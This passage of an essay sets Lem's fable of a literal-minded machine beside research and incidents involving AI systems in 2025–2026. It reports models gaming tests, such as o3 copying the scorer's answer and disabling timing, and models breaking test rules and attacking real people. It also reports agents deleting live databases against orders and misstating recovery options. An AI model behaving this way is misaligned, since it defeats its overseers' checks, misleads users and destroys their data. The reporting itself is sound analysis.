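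Heffernan also thinks that talk of rogue machines distracts people from the environmental and social damage that technology companies are already doing. She does not discuss Lem, but her objection applies to anyone who offers the N machine as proof that computers obey too literally. The zits vanish because Lem chose to make them vanish. He could have written a machine that asked for confirmation first, and that would have proved just as little. Adding many stories about genies does not strengthen the evidence, because the writers chose those endings too.

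A parable can still make a distinction easier to see. Limiting an order's wording is different from limiting its effects, whether or not anyone ever builds a machine like Trurl's, and a reader can check this by thinking it through. Only observation can show how often real systems fail in this way. Wiener's argument also holds without the monkey's paw, because a program that chooses its moves by a score has no way to account for whatever the score leaves out. Heffernan accepts something similar when she says that readers should take fiction seriously, though not literally.

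Her worry about misplaced blame is a weaker objection to this story, which ends with the machine telling its user that the damage is his fault. Lem put his predictions in a different book, *Summa Technologiae*, also published in 1964. In a passage that Brown quotes, he dismissed the revolt of thinking machines as a myth that made them too much like people, and expected dangers "that we cannot even imagine today". By that standard, the N machine is a poor forecast because it acts like a person: it bickers with its maker and seeks compliments.

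## How AI systems of 2025 and 2026 compare with the machine

Like Trurl's machine and unlike Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) take orders in ordinary sentences. Many also work as agents, which run commands and change files instead of only answering. Researchers can therefore give them unclear or incomplete orders and count the outcomes.

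### Guessing and asking

Models usually pick one reasonable meaning of an ambiguous request and rarely check whether it is the one the user intended. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave models requests with several valid readings. In one, "seniority" could mean an employee's age, rank or joining date. The researchers ran each request once for every reading, with a simulated user who wanted that reading and corrected the model when it assumed something else. They did not tell the models that the requests were ambiguous.

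GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading models of early 2026, mostly answered straight away. Depending on the type of task, only 19% to 38% of their conversations were free of wrong assumptions and needless questions. No single guess can suit every user in the test, so even a model that guesses well will often fail. The general-knowledge part has 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings in total, so a model that always picked one valid reading and never asked would succeed about 31% of the time. GPT-5.4 (32%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (30.5%) did about as well.

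Telling a model to ask questions does not fix this by itself. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 made about a third as many wrong assumptions on the general-knowledge questions, but its conversations became more than twice as long, and it returned to points already covered nearly twice per conversation. The share of clean conversations fell to 25%. A prompt that the researchers refined by reviewing 600 conversations raised it to 39%.

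Even older models could often spot an ambiguity that they didn't mention. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many that were clear. When asked the questions themselves, even the models that requested clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

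Users also leave things out, as Klapaucius did when he failed to mention the sky. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 56% of the opening instructions in 100 real conversations with coding agents omitted something the job turned out to need. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that tries the payment again. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that only adds the module will charge customers twice.

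Liu and colleagues then built 64 programming and research tasks of this kind, in which the agent could discover every missing requirement by inspecting the project. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks at the first attempt when the instruction listed all the requirements, but only 11% when it did not. When they told the model to treat the incomplete instruction as the whole specification, as a literal genie would, its success rate fell to 3%. All eight of the strongest models did better when they treated the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, but they still scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with the full instruction. Everyday requests presumably go better, because the tasks are deliberately severe. In 39% of them, the short instruction covers none of the five requirements.

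An omitted restriction is harder to notice than an omitted goal, because the work still gets done. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 48 tasks under different conditions in a total of 20,160 runs. When they removed the rules about what an agent was allowed to do, or made them vague, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given. Still, the results show that a finished task is poor evidence that the agent stayed within the limits its user had in mind.

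Trurl's machine doesn't ask clarifying questions either, but Klapaucius had already stated his order explicitly, so he would probably have given the same catastrophic answer if asked.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets its stated goal, or passes its test, in a way its designers did not want. Many researchers call this "reward hacking", because developers train these systems by rewarding results that score well. In a well-known early case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles collecting power-ups instead. The program had no concept of a race, so ignorance is enough to explain its behavior.

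Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for newer models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated in METR's tests. One task was to write a fast program, whose output METR would compare with a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it without doing the calculation. It also disabled part of the timing process, so that it appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast.

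METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour. A model's answer to a later question also doesn't prove that it was considering the user's intention while it worked.

METR therefore tried stating the intention in advance on a different task, running each wording twenty times. Rogero (2026) reports the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

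| What METR added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between the rows may be due to chance. Even so, o3 planned to cheat in most runs under every wording, and an unclear order is unlikely to explain that. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

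Cheating was common only in certain conditions. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one research task. METR suggests that cheating was more frequent where the model could read the scoring code, which made the test easier to get around. Training may explain why a model would do something it can recognise as unwanted. According to Rogero, if cheating raises the score during training, training strengthens the habit, regardless of what the model can say about its designers' wishes.

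Later models have continued to cheat. Rogero cites a June 2026 report by Cursor, which makes a coding program, in which an automated auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

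The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has reported a similar pattern in tests of hacking skill, where the rules limit which systems a model may attack. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it examined tried to break the rules some of the time. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding, so its evidence is less clear than o3's ten answers of "no". In some cases, however, a model had considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead.

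In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI test it was taking (AISI 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. As in the original incident, it also often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and it is hard to tell whether such a convenient conclusion was a mistake or an excuse.

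Some models also exploit the wording of an order when it conflicts with a goal they already have. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and then an ambiguous instruction from a user who wanted something incompatible with it. The stronger models identified the ambiguity and used it to pursue their own goal, reasoning explicitly about the conflict.

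Bensinger's phrase about a genie that knows but doesn't care suits o3's ten answers about as well as it suits Trurl's machine, but Trurl's machine really does make Nothing. If it had been gaming its specification, it would have painted the sky black and asked for praise. It comes closest to gaming when it demands a favourable verdict from Klapaucius before finishing the job.

### Deleted databases

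In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reproduces an exchange in which he said the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze".

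The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what the options were.

In April 2026, an agent running Claude inside Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on, and this time the backups were lost as well. The agent's task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, and the hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase the volume without asking for confirmation.

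PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, began to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. But Railway kept separate disaster backups, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A model's confession after the fact is weak evidence of what went on at the time, but models also guess in this way in controlled tests.

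Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and worded each one in 32 ways, from precise to very vague. The agents worked in isolated copies of real systems and could run commands without approval. In the runs where an agent took action, it affected the wrong thing or went further than the task required 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent. These rates don't estimate how often agents wreck real databases, because most of the prompts were vague on purpose and the models were not the strongest available.

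When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agents acted were safe, compared with 9% when it described the target most vaguely. The possible damage had almost no effect on how often the agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the prompt placed the work on a contained system, and in 64% when it placed the work on a shared one where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. They asked more questions when they couldn't tell which object the user meant, but hardly any more when the possible damage was greater.

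After Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Crane called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message or an email to a person. These measures limit what an agent can affect, whereas Lemkin's prohibition depended on the agent obeying it.

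Trurl's machine could not bring back the zits, and neither agent restored what it had erased, so people had to do it for both agents. Unlike the agents, the machine had been ordered to destroy things, told the truth about what it could not restore, and worked slowly enough for Klapaucius to interrupt it. Crane had nine seconds to step in and didn't know that anything was happening. His hosting company had kept another copy of what was erased, but nobody had kept a copy of the zits.
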